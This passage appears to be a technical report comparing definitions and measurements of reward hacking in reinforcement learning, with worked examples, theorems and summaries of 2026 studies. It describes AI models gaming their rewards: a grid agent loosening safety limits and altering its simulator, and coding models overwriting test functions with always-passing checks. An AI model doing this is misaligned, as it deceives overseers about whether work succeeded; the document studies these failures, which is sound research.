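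The paper uses a tie-breaking rule to keep the two values distinct. A constant reward function is uninformed and makes every policy optimal. If the agent broke ties by taking the first policy on a fixed list, it could end up following the best uninformed policy, and the two values would be equal. Instead, the agent takes the first distribution of outcomes on a fixed list.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and failed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then changes the simulator to keep the tests passing. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid as it was, and one that acted at random would hardly ever get a change accepted, so in this example only a competent agent is likely to cause a catastrophe.

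### How much a safe proxy must contain

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must carry about the true reward to keep such an agent above the threshold. Let $p$ be the average probability with which a capable agent could bring about a single chosen outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best uninformed function. If the true return is at least $V^\dagger$, then

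$$I(R; \tilde{R}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

$I$ is the mutual information in bits, and $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$.

A simple case explains the factor $1/p$. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into $1/p$ groups, and the environment allows only one group. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in every group. Each group needs its own information, so the total needed is the sum over all $1/p$ groups.

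Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, and $p$ is one in a billion. The divergence is 2.3 bits, so the proxy must carry at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A human choice between two outcomes carries at most one bit, so getting that much information from comparisons alone would take billions of them. But a reward model built on a language model also learns about people's preferences from its pretraining text, which is far larger than 290 megabytes.

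Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, with terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. The formula gives terabytes per outcome only if $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is around $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. A value of one in a million gives only 9 bits.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences don't fit this assumption, since a single rule against blackouts covers an enormous number of outcomes. An extension of the theorem lets outcomes within a group share the same reward, and $p$ then becomes the probability of reaching the easiest group. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for narrow groups. But if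 a capable agent could always reach some outcome in one broad group, such as those where the grid keeps running safely, $p$ would be 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits in the numerical example. The theorem makes the worry precise, but it doesn't show that realistic proxies carry too little information.

Their other main result, which they call "Goldilocks' law", is more encouraging. They limit the agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the best uninformed policies. However few bits the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some penalty strength give a true return above $V_0$. This requires only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true return. As with a reference policy, the first small step of optimization improves the true return if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the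 starting policies, and a little information about the true reward is enough to produce such a correlation. The theorem gives no method for finding the right penalty strength, and the gain it guarantees may be very small.

### Why they dropped the unrelated goal

Marklund and colleagues dropped the unrelated-goal value in their later paper because it depends on what a competent agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. If such an agent controls a lot, it may destroy what people have built. If it can only choose among answers A to D, an arbitrary goal leads to a random answer, worth 5 on average, which may be better than having no model. Using this value to define catastrophe also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theory is supposed to determine whether arbitrary goals lead to catastrophe.

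The orthogonal value involves no agent, so it avoids this problem. The no-agent value also avoids a related weakness of the contemporary value, which depends on what uninformed actions happen to do.

### Labels, priors and bad starting points

The orthogonal value depends on the programming language used to describe the world. One could design a language in which the best city in Minecraft has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect all common languages to give similar results. This seems right for large worlds but not for small ones. If the only states are the four answers, a uniform draw is worth 5, while a program that always prints the first answer is worth 0 or 10, depending on whether A or C comes first.

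The formula gives the wrong result if the no-agent value is below the orthogonal value. Suppose users would get 3 without a model and the orthogonal value is 5. The threshold for $\eta = 0.5$ is then 4, so "always B" counts as 0.5-catastrophic although it leaves users better off than having no model. Marklund and colleagues restrict the definition to cases where the no-agent value is higher, and they regard exceptions in realistic settings as contrived. I'm less sure about emergencies. A patient with no insulin has a very low no-agent value, and almost any pump would improve on that. Saying that a bad pump does no harm is then true but unhelpful, because the real alternative is a better pump.

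Both reference values also depend on a prior, the designer's uncertainty before working out what to specify. In the gridworld, if the starting state were completely random and people made no progress, the no-agent value would be 0 and the scale would have no length. The performance being judged is averaged over the same prior, so it describes a way of designing agents rather than a particular agent. If one design in a hundred falls to the orthogonal value and the others match the no-agent value, the average is only 0.01-catastrophic.

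### When other agents are already in use

"No agent" is clear enough when a designer is considering the first agent. Once other agents exist, it can mean several things. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that always answers D, with a true return of 6. If the strong model S would otherwise stay in service, the no-agent value is 8.7 and the release does harm. If users would otherwise switch to a rival's model with a true return of 5.5, the release helps them. If no AI models existed, users might get a return of 3, or less if they had forgotten how to do the task themselves.

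Taken most literally, the no-agent baseline removes only the agent and leaves everything else in place. This suits a single developer's decision but can hide harm that several developers do together. Suppose two companies have the same model, worth 6 to users, and each would release it if the other didn't. Without either release, users would get 7. Each company's no-agent value is 6, so neither release counts as harmful, even though users get 6 instead of 7.

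Measuring every release from the current state of the world makes earlier damage part of the baseline, as with the broken vase. Suppose the orthogonal value is 0 and ten releases in a row each lower the current value by 5 percent. Each release is only 0.05-catastrophic relative to its own starting point, but together they remove about 40 percent of the original value. Keeping the starting date fixed avoids this, but estimates of the world without agents become more speculative every year.

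## Where the definitions disagree about the same proxy

Each definition specifies which policies to compare, which reward functions count as proxies, where the threshold for a bad result lies, and whether the result has a scale. A difference in any of these can change the verdict on a proxy.

| Baseline | Policies compared | What counts as a proxy | Threshold | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
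| Every other policy | Any two in a chosen set | Any reward function | True return of the other policy in the pair | None |
| Reference policy | Proxy-optimal policies and the reference | Positive correlation with the true reward under the reference | True return of the reference | None |
| Best policy | Proxy-optimal policies and the best one | Any reward function | A chosen tolerance below the best return | Regret, or normalized regret |
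| Distribution of policies | Pairs drawn at random | Any reward function | True return of the other policy in the pair | Share of pairs misordered |
| No agent | The deployed policy and the world without it | No proxy needed | No-agent value | Share of the drop to the orthogonal value |

Only the reference-policy definition requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under the reference policy before it can count as hackable. The true reward with its sign flipped never meets this requirement, so it isn't hackable relative to any reference policy, even though it fails badly under the pairwise and regret definitions.

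Some recent definitions don't fit the scheme because they compare rewards instead of policies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward of some state-action pair is far above its true reward. Whether a proxy meets this definition depends on how it is scaled and shifted. In the four-answer example, the proxy overestimates D by 2 points. Subtracting 2 from every proxy reward removes this overestimate, and adding 100 makes every answer look badly overestimated, but training leads to "always D" with the original proxy and both shifted versions.

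The same paper measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute difference between the two rewards over what the policy does. "Always D" scores 2, the ideal policy "always C" scores 5, and the useless "always A" gets a perfect 0. *Privacy Without Regret* uses a signed "hacking gap", the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the selected answers. This gap is 2 for "always D" and −5 for "always C", which is a more sensible order. Both measures describe how wrong the proxy is about a policy's behaviour, not how good the behaviour is.

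### The verdicts side by side

The next table shows how each definition classifies the four-answer proxy. Fully optimizing this proxy gives "always D", which has a true return of 6. For the last row, we assume that answer A amounts to giving no answer, so the no-agent value is 0.

| Baseline | True return of the baseline | Verdict | Question answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every other policy | Varies | Hackable | Is every path that raises the proxy return safe? |
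| Weak model W | 2.4 | Not hackable | Was it worth training W on this proxy? |
| Strong model S | 8.7 | Hackable | Was it worth training S on this proxy? |
| Best policy, "always C" | 10 | Normalized regret of 0.4 | How much was lost? |
| Uniform random answers | 5 | Better by 1 | Is the result better than chance? |
| No answer | 0 | Better by 6 | Did deploying the model do harm? |

These verdicts are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. A developer who started from S made the model worse and ended up 4 points below the best policy, yet users are still better off than with no answer. The first row's verdict is the weakest negative one in the table, since it means only that some path goes wrong, and the path from W to "always D" mostly doesn't.

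Paraphrasing a definition can easily change its baseline. Wang and colleagues describe Skalse and colleagues' definition as covering cases where optimizing the proxy strictly decreases true performance. A decrease is measured from a starting point, so this wording replaces the comparison of every pair of policies with a comparison against the starting model. The four-answer proxy is hackable under the original definition, but under the paraphrase a run from W involves no reward hacking, because it raises the true return from 2.4 to 6.

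*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the original definition to language models, averaging returns over prompts and answers. It also describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that scores each answer against the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the proxy reward of every answer to one prompt therefore does not affect GRPO. The result under the pairwise definition also stays the same, because every policy's proxy return changes by the same amount. But the added constant can change whether the function qualifies as a proxy under a reference policy, so the two definitions can disagree even though the threshold and the trained model stay the same.

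### When one verdict implies another

Some verdicts do constrain others. The relations below and their short proofs are original to this report. They use one number, $m$, the lowest true return of any proxy-optimal policy, which is 6 in the four-answer example.

Raising the reference policy's true return can turn a safe verdict into a hackable one but never the reverse, as long as the proxy still qualifies. The reference has no influence on which policies are proxy-optimal, so it can't change $m$. A qualifying proxy is hackable relative to the reference exactly when

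$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) > m.$$

The qualifying condition is necessary because model T has a true return of 9.6 but the proxy doesn't qualify under T. In other cases, researchers who disagree about the right reference could settle the verdict for all of them by estimating $m$.

If every proxy-optimal policy has zero regret, the proxy is safe relative to every reference. In that case $m$ is the highest true return any policy can have, so no reference can exceed it. The converse fails because of the correlation condition. The flipped true reward is not hackable relative to any reference, but its regret is as large as possible.

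A pair can have zero regret and still be hackable. Suppose the proxy reward for C were 9 instead of 5. Full optimization would then lead to "always C", the best policy. But a model that answers C 80 percent of the time and A otherwise has a true return of 8 and a proxy return of 7.2, while "always D" has a lower true return of 6 and a higher proxy return of 8, so the pair is still hackable. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that unhackability neither implies nor is implied by Brown and colleagues' $\epsilon$-value alignment, which requires a policy to be nearly optimal in every state. "Always C" is perfectly aligned in that sense, although the modified pair is hackable. A constant proxy is unhackable but gives a model no reason to prefer C to A.

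Zero regret also describes only where optimization ends, not how long it takes. Shang and colleagues describe a proxy error that is harmful but doesn't cause reward hacking. If the starting model gives a bad answer more often than the best one, and the proxy scores the bad answer above the model's average but below the best answer, training can stall near the bad answer. A developer who stops training then has a poor model, even though the proxy has zero regret.

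If a proxy and true reward are unhackable on a policy set, a proxy-optimal policy in that set can have a lower true return than a reference policy in the set only if their proxy returns are equal. If the optimal policy's proxy return were strictly higher and its true return lower, the two rewards would rank the policies in opposite orders, which unhackability forbids. When the proxy returns are equal, unhackability doesn't determine how the true returns compare.

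The exception can make the pairwise definition the more lenient one. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. The first has the usual four answers, but the proxy gives C the same 8 points as D. The second is so hard that every answer gets 0 from both reward functions. This pair of reward functions is unhackable on the set of deterministic policies, because the proxy ties C with D and otherwise ranks the answers correctly.

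Suppose the reference policy now answers C to the first prompt. The correlation is 1, and the reference's true return is 5. A policy that answers D instead also gets the highest possible proxy return, but its true return is only 3. Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as hackable if some proxy-optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference, so this proxy is hackable relative to the reference. If the policy set contains all stochastic policies, Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 implies that any such proxy is also hackable under their definition, unless it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A trivial proxy can still be hackable relative to the reference. For example, a proxy that gives a reward of 8 for every answer to the first prompt and 0 for every answer to the second also has a correlation of 1 under this reference, and every policy is proxy-optimal,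 including those with a lower true return than the reference.

Safety relative to a weak reference guarantees only that the trained policy's regret is no larger than the reference's, which may be very large. For example, if we add a fifth answer with a true reward of 1,000 and a proxy reward of 0, and W never gives it, the correlation under W and W's true return stay the same. The proxy is therefore still safe relative to W, but the regret of "always D" rises from 4 to 994.

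A milder version of the disagreement occurs with just the four original answers. If their proxy rewards are 0, 8, 5 and 3, the correlation under W is still 0.73. Training leads to "always B", which is safe relative to W but has a regret of 6.

A policy that does no worse than the reference does no harm, provided the reference is at least as good as having no agent. If the reference is worse than having no agent, a policy can beat it and still do harm.

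### Repairing a proxy until two definitions are satisfied

Instead of restraining the policy, a developer can correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes a method for this, preference-based reward repair, and proves that the result satisfies both the pairwise and the reference-based definition. The method adds a learned correction $g$ to the designer's proxy:

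1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, and ask people which run they prefer in each pair of one run from each policy.
3. Refit the correction to all the preferences collected so far, and return to the first step.

Many corrections can fit the same preferences. If people prefer the reference's run but the proxy ranks it lower, the method could either raise the reward of the preferred run or lower that of the other. The loss function favours lowering. Write $D^+$ for the pairs that the original proxy ranks as people do, $D^-$ for the other pairs, and $g(\tau)$ for the total discounted correction along a run $\tau$. The loss is

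$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|} \sum_{D^+} \left[ g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2 \right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|} \sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual penalty for failing to predict the preferences. The next term discourages changes where the proxy was already right, and the last discourages changes to preferred runs. The researchers chose this design because most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that overvalue some behaviour.

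In the four-answer example, suppose the reference always answers C. The method first compares D with C, people prefer C, and the method lowers D's reward below 5. The next policy always answers C, so one preference is enough to correct the proxy. The paper proves that, in a problem constructed to show this advantage, with $n$ possible actions, the method needs one preference, while comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ on average.

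If the reference always answers B instead, people prefer D, which the proxy already ranks higher. So the method leaves the proxy unchanged and stops at "always D", with a regret of 4. The paper includes a small example of this failure too.

### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem about reward hacking applies whenever the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds. It states that this policy's true return is then at least the reference's. The proof assumes that all runs start in the same state, that people compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and that their preferences are noiseless and depend on the runs' regret. It also assumes that the repaired reward fits every preference. The argument has four steps:

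1. Because the policy hasn't changed, the previous round already compared every one of its runs with every run of the reference.
2. The repaired reward ranks all these pairs as people do, which means by true regret.
3. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and no run of the reference can have less.
4. Each of the policy's runs therefore has at most as much true regret as any run of the reference. Averaging over runs gives the theorem.

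The trained policy can't have a lower true return than the reference, so it can't be reward hacking relative to the reference, which requires a lower true return. The trained policy is also optimal for the repaired reward, so the reference can't have a higher repaired return. Together, these two facts rule out a reversed pair if the policy set contains only these two policies.

The second guarantee adds little to the first. The paper satisfies the stricter definition by restricting the policy set to two policies, a case that Bhamidipaty and colleagues excluded from Theorem 2. With only two policies, the definition requires just that the repaired reward and the true reward not rank them in opposite orders. Over all policies, the two rewards are still a hackable pair unless one of them is trivial or they are equivalent.

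The first guarantee also has a gap when several policies tie for the highest repaired return. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers all of them, but the theorem covers only the one that training found. The others may include policies that nobody compared with the reference.

In another respect, the proof establishes more than the theorem states, because its fourth step compares the trained policy with the reference's best run, not its average. If W is the reference, its possible answers include C, so under these assumptions the final policy must always answer C, even though W's true return is only 2.4. The reference therefore matters mainly for its range of behaviour. In practice, people compare only a sample, and with 19 answers from W in a round, the chance that at least one is C is about 62 percent.

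The paper also compares a variant of the method with the best possible policy. This variant sometimes replaces the usual pair of policies with the two whose comparison would be most informative. If a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total regret of the compared policies over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The average couldn't tend to zero if one of the two policies were always a mediocre reference, so the variant must eventually stop using that reference. The main experiments used the simpler version, which has no such guarantee.

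### The repair experiments

The researchers tested the method on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators and the tomato-watering gridworld. They simulated people's preferences from the true reward, with noise. Each round compared every run from one policy with every run from the other. This gave 361 preferences per round in the traffic simulator and the gridworld, with 19 runs from each policy, 1,521 in the glucose simulator and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator.

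The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference in all four environments. The researchers also compared repair with learning a reward from scratch, other ways of correcting the proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalties. After two proxy updates, repair did much better than every alternative, except in traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. They later repeated the comparison with the methods that learn from preferences, using nine random seeds. In every environment except traffic, repair was significantly better than each of these methods in at least one round. After human feedback began, none of them was significantly better than repair in any environment.

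The gridworld shows why the alternatives struggled. After 1,800 preferences, the reward learned from scratch rewarded the robot for standing on any tomato cell, because people had always preferred runs that visited more tomatoes, so the robot learned to stay on one cell. Another method corrected the proxy without using a reference policy. Its robot kept heading for the sprinkler, so people compared only runs in that part of the grid, and the correction increased the reward for tomatoes along the way. Repair without its two extra loss terms also did badly, because it overvalued the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered.

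Replacing the reference with a randomly initialized policy hardly changed the results, which fits the point about the range of behaviour. But when the researchers replaced the proxy with a random network, which they tried only in the gridworld, the method no longer came close to the best performance. The method needs a proxy that is already partly right, although it doesn't test for a positive correlation.

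Longer training on the repaired reward improved the pandemic policy but eventually worsened performance in the glucose simulator. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the experiments used noisy preferences and a limited sample of runs. The researchers recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as they used during the repair. This is sensible, but a developer who needs that limit can't treat the repaired reward as safe to optimize fully.

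## Choosing the baseline for a fine-tuning run

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during fine-tuning, so a single run offers several possible baselines. Suppose a coding model solves 50 percent of a set of test problems before fine-tuning, 70 percent halfway through and 60 percent at the end, while its proxy reward rises throughout. The final model scores 10 points higher than the starting checkpoint but 10 points lower than the halfway checkpoint.

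A developer can use the gain to decide whether to replace the old model with the new one, and the loss to decide which checkpoint to release. To measure how much a flaw in the reward lowered the final result, the developer needs a matched run, which repeats the training with the flaw removed. If the matched run ends at 75 percent instead of 60, the flaw lowered the result by 15 points. If it also rises to 70 and falls back to 60, the decline probably has some other cause, such as overfitting to the training problems.

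### The rise-and-fall curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured curves of this shape for language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the true reward. They trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this model. They then optimized language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

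Before plotting the results, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. The height of a curve is therefore the gain over the starting model. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from that model, these formulas fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on such things as the size of the proxy.

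The formulas also show the range over which the two baselines give different results. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $\alpha/\beta$, twice as far out. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, a model past its peak is still better than the model it started from until the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the curve returns to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula is only a fit, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope goes to infinity.

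Setting every starting model's reward to zero hides how good the model already was. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less true reward between its start and its peak, although both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The proxy was therefore about equally flawed for both, and the larger policy improved less because it had less to gain.

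Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't change the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, which resembled stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### The fall from the peak

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures the loss from the peak instead. It scales true returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtracts the highest true return during optimization from the final one. If 0 and 100 percent are the worst and best possible scores, this "normalised drop height" is −0.1 for the run that goes from 50 to 70 to 60 percent.

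A run that rises from 50 to 90 and then drops to 70 gets −0.2, and so does one that falls straight from 50 to 30, although the first improved the model by 20 points and the second made it 20 points worse. A run that never leaves 50 gets a perfect score of 0. The measure is useful for studying when to stop, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the training was worthwhile.

The paper's experiments covered 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, proxies and settings. Each proxy blended the true reward with a random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases.

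The paper also gives a rule for stopping before any fall. It requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the two reward functions, after removing the parts that can't affect how they rank policies. Suppose training follows steepest ascent, always changing the occupancy measure in the direction that raises proxy return fastest. Each time the policy reaches a boundary, for example because the probability of some answer has fallen to zero, it has to turn, and the proxy return then rises more slowly. The rule stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

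$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}, \tilde{R}) - J(\pi_i, \tilde{R})}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert \tilde{R} \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \tilde{R} \rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector after the same removal.

In the four-answer example, the angle is 44.5 degrees and the length is 5.83, so the threshold is 4.09. The first stretch raises the proxy return by 5.83 per unit of distance and ends when the probability of A reaches zero. The next stretch, which mostly replaces B with D, raises it by only 3.56 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops at the end of the first stretch.

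| Starting model | True return at the start | Where the rule stops | Peak | Full optimization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 2.4 | 6.15 | 6.54 | 6 |
| S | 8.7 | 9.08 | 9.2 | 6 |

Starting from S, the rule gains 0.38, while full optimization would lose 2.7. The rule misses a little of the possible improvement because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, and the second stretch would be harmful for some of them. If the bound on the angle is correct, the policy where the rule stops can't be worse than the starting model.

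In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 percent on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when about four runs in five had no fall to prevent. A developer also has to estimate the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small.

### Finding the peak

Developers without such a rule can choose the checkpoint with the highest measured true reward, but noise inflates that score. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of problems at each of 20 checkpoints, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The best of the 20 measurements will average about 69 percent, so a flat run will seem to have fallen by about 9 points. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and measuring its true reward on another.

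The choice of checkpoint can also determine whether a new training method looks useful. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Their method first trains briefly on clean data, then restricts later updates to the main directions in which that training changed the model. They measured true reward without the loophole, at the peak and after one and two passes through the training data.

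| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted updates, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The methods differ by less than 0.04 at their peaks and by more than 0.5 after two passes. The new method therefore offers little to a developer who can measure true reward often enough to find the peak, but it could help a lot if the developer has to choose a stopping time in advance.

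### A legal model that stopped answering

Some researchers try to detect overoptimization from the relation between the two curves. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The proxy rewarded citations, legal terms and length, but not correctness. They standardized each feature against the starting model's outputs.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent. The share of outputs with a readable yes or no fell from 90 to 10.9 percent, so the model had mostly stopped answering. It was right on 65.7 percent of the 35 or so questions it still answered, compared with 55.6 percent of those it answered before training. With so few answers, the 95 percent interval runs from 49 to 79 percent, so this is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

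The prompt asked for the answer at the end of the output, which was limited to 256 tokens. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, and outputs grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut off its answers. Sahoo and Shenk suggest testing the model with a larger limit to tell which happened.

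One of their measures is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of outputs. It stayed around zero during training and ended at −0.02. This shows that the proxy wasn't tracking correctness, but it doesn't show whether correctness was high or low.

A correlation this weak also matters for Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under the reference policy. Before training, a separate score based on the same three features was slightly lower for correct answers than for wrong ones. If the proxy had the same relation to correctness, it wouldn't meet this requirement with the starting model as the reference policy, and a 43-point loss in accuracy wouldn't count as reward hacking.

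Their other measure, the "Regret Gap", compares gains since the start of training. With $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ for those gains, measured on smoothed rewards, it is

$$\text{Regret Gap} = \Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

Despite its name, the gap doesn't involve the best possible policy. The factor $\alpha$ is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, both calculated from the first tenth of training. It converts between the scales of the two rewards, assuming that they rise together at first. The gap ended at about 1.1, which Sahoo and Shenk interpret as the proxy reward rising without a matching rise in the true reward.

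Their own checkpoints cast doubt on the assumption. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, all within the first tenth of the run, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions was 50, 44 and 33 percent, while the proxy reward rose. If the true reward falls during calibration, $\alpha$ becomes negative and further losses count as normal. Suppose the proxy rises by 2 for every 1 that the true reward falls, which makes $\alpha = -2$. If the proxy then rises by 1 more and the true reward falls by 0.5 more, the gap is $1 - (-2)(-0.5) = 0$, so the formula would show no reward hacking in a run that got steadily worse from the start.

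Another problem is that the measure of true reward makes the run look almost harmless compared with its start. The measure gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right 50 percent of the time and wrong 40 percent, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it was right 7.2 percent of the time and wrong 3.7 percent, for an average of about 0.035. Accuracy collapsed, but the average fell by only about 0.065. This may still be the right scale for users who would rather have no legal answer than a wrong one.

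### Counting hacks

Researchers often count hacks instead of comparing returns. They check each answer against a standard for the task, so they don't seem to need another policy as a baseline.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with built-in loopholes. In their main setup, the prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but doesn't show it. If the model writes its own function with that name, passing it earns the same reward as passing the real tests. The researchers separately run each solution against the full set of ground-truth tests.

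They label an answer a hack if the code passes the model's own tests but fails the full ones. They also count attempts, where the code fails the full tests and the model has written harmful ones. Harmful tests accept a placeholder solution, reject a correct one, or are weaker than the full tests. A correct solution also counts as a hack if it comes with harmful tests. A model that solved every problem but always added weak tests would therefore have a hack rate of 100 percent, whereas counting only wrong solutions that earned the reward would give 0. The broader count is better for detecting a tendency to interfere with tests, and the narrower one is better for measuring how much the interference reduces true performance.

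Papers also divide by different totals when they calculate hacking rates. *SimHack* uses all sampled answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses only the solutions that pass the visible tests, and found rates of 10 to 14 percent on LeetCode problems for three models after reinforcement learning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses only test examples where hacking is possible. In two of its three settings, that is half of the examples, so a reported rate of 40 percent would be 20 percent of all answers.

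When no program can identify a hack, a language model often has to judge. Biddulph and Carroll checked their model judges by having two people label 120 examples each. The judges agreed with the people 88 percent of the time, and the people agreed with each other 93 percent. Errors of this size matter most when hacking is rare. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of honest answers, a model that never hacks will have a measured hacking rate of 5 percent.

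### Starting models that already hack

A hack rate measured only after training doesn't show what training changed. Moya and colleagues started with a model that already exploited its verifier after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They then trained it using GRPO with five random seeds, and the hack rate moved in the same direction in all five runs.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
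| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the verifier accepts | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of accepted ones | 56.2% | 97.8% |
| Wrong but accepted answers, as a share of all | 39.0% | 97.2% |

Reporting only the final rate would attribute to GRPO hacks that the model had learned earlier. The hack rate also rises more when measured over all answers (58 points) than over accepted answers (42 points), because the verifier accepted far fewer answers at the start.

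In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tried to avoid a starting model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They chose Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which came out in late 2024, before such training became standard. In a newer model, that training could mask the hacking they wanted to study or interact with it.

Even these models tried to overwrite the test function in a large share of answers from the first step, when Wu and Tang let them do so without telling them to. Most attempts failed because the models wrote tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. This pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. The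 initial hack rate is therefore high only if it includes failed attempts.

Older models make sense for studying whether a training method can produce hacking by itself, but a company that starts from a newer model needs measurements on that model. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and these ended with hack rates of 79 and 75 percent.

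A model's initial hacking rate is a poor guide to when hacking takes over. *SimHack* defines the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Some models with higher initial rates had a later onset than models with lower ones. The onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. Even with the same recipe, the median onset in five runs differed from the median in five other runs by about 24 percent on average, so comparing single runs could easily mislead.

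### Matched runs

Wu and Tang also trained both models without write access to the tests. They measured hack rates with write access and problem-solving without it, so a model couldn't raise its problem-solving score by changing the tests. The table also includes their remedy, which reduces the reward when a model's internal activity resembles a pattern they associate with taking shortcuts.

| Model and training | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved | HumanEval problems solved |
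| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini, write access | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, write access and remedy | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, no write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, write access | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, write access and remedy | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no write access | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |

The loophole lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 14 points on LeetCode and by about 11 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark that it hadn't trained on. The remedy looks excellent compared with the run without it, but the model still hacks ten times as much as in the matched run and scores about 3 points lower on each benchmark.

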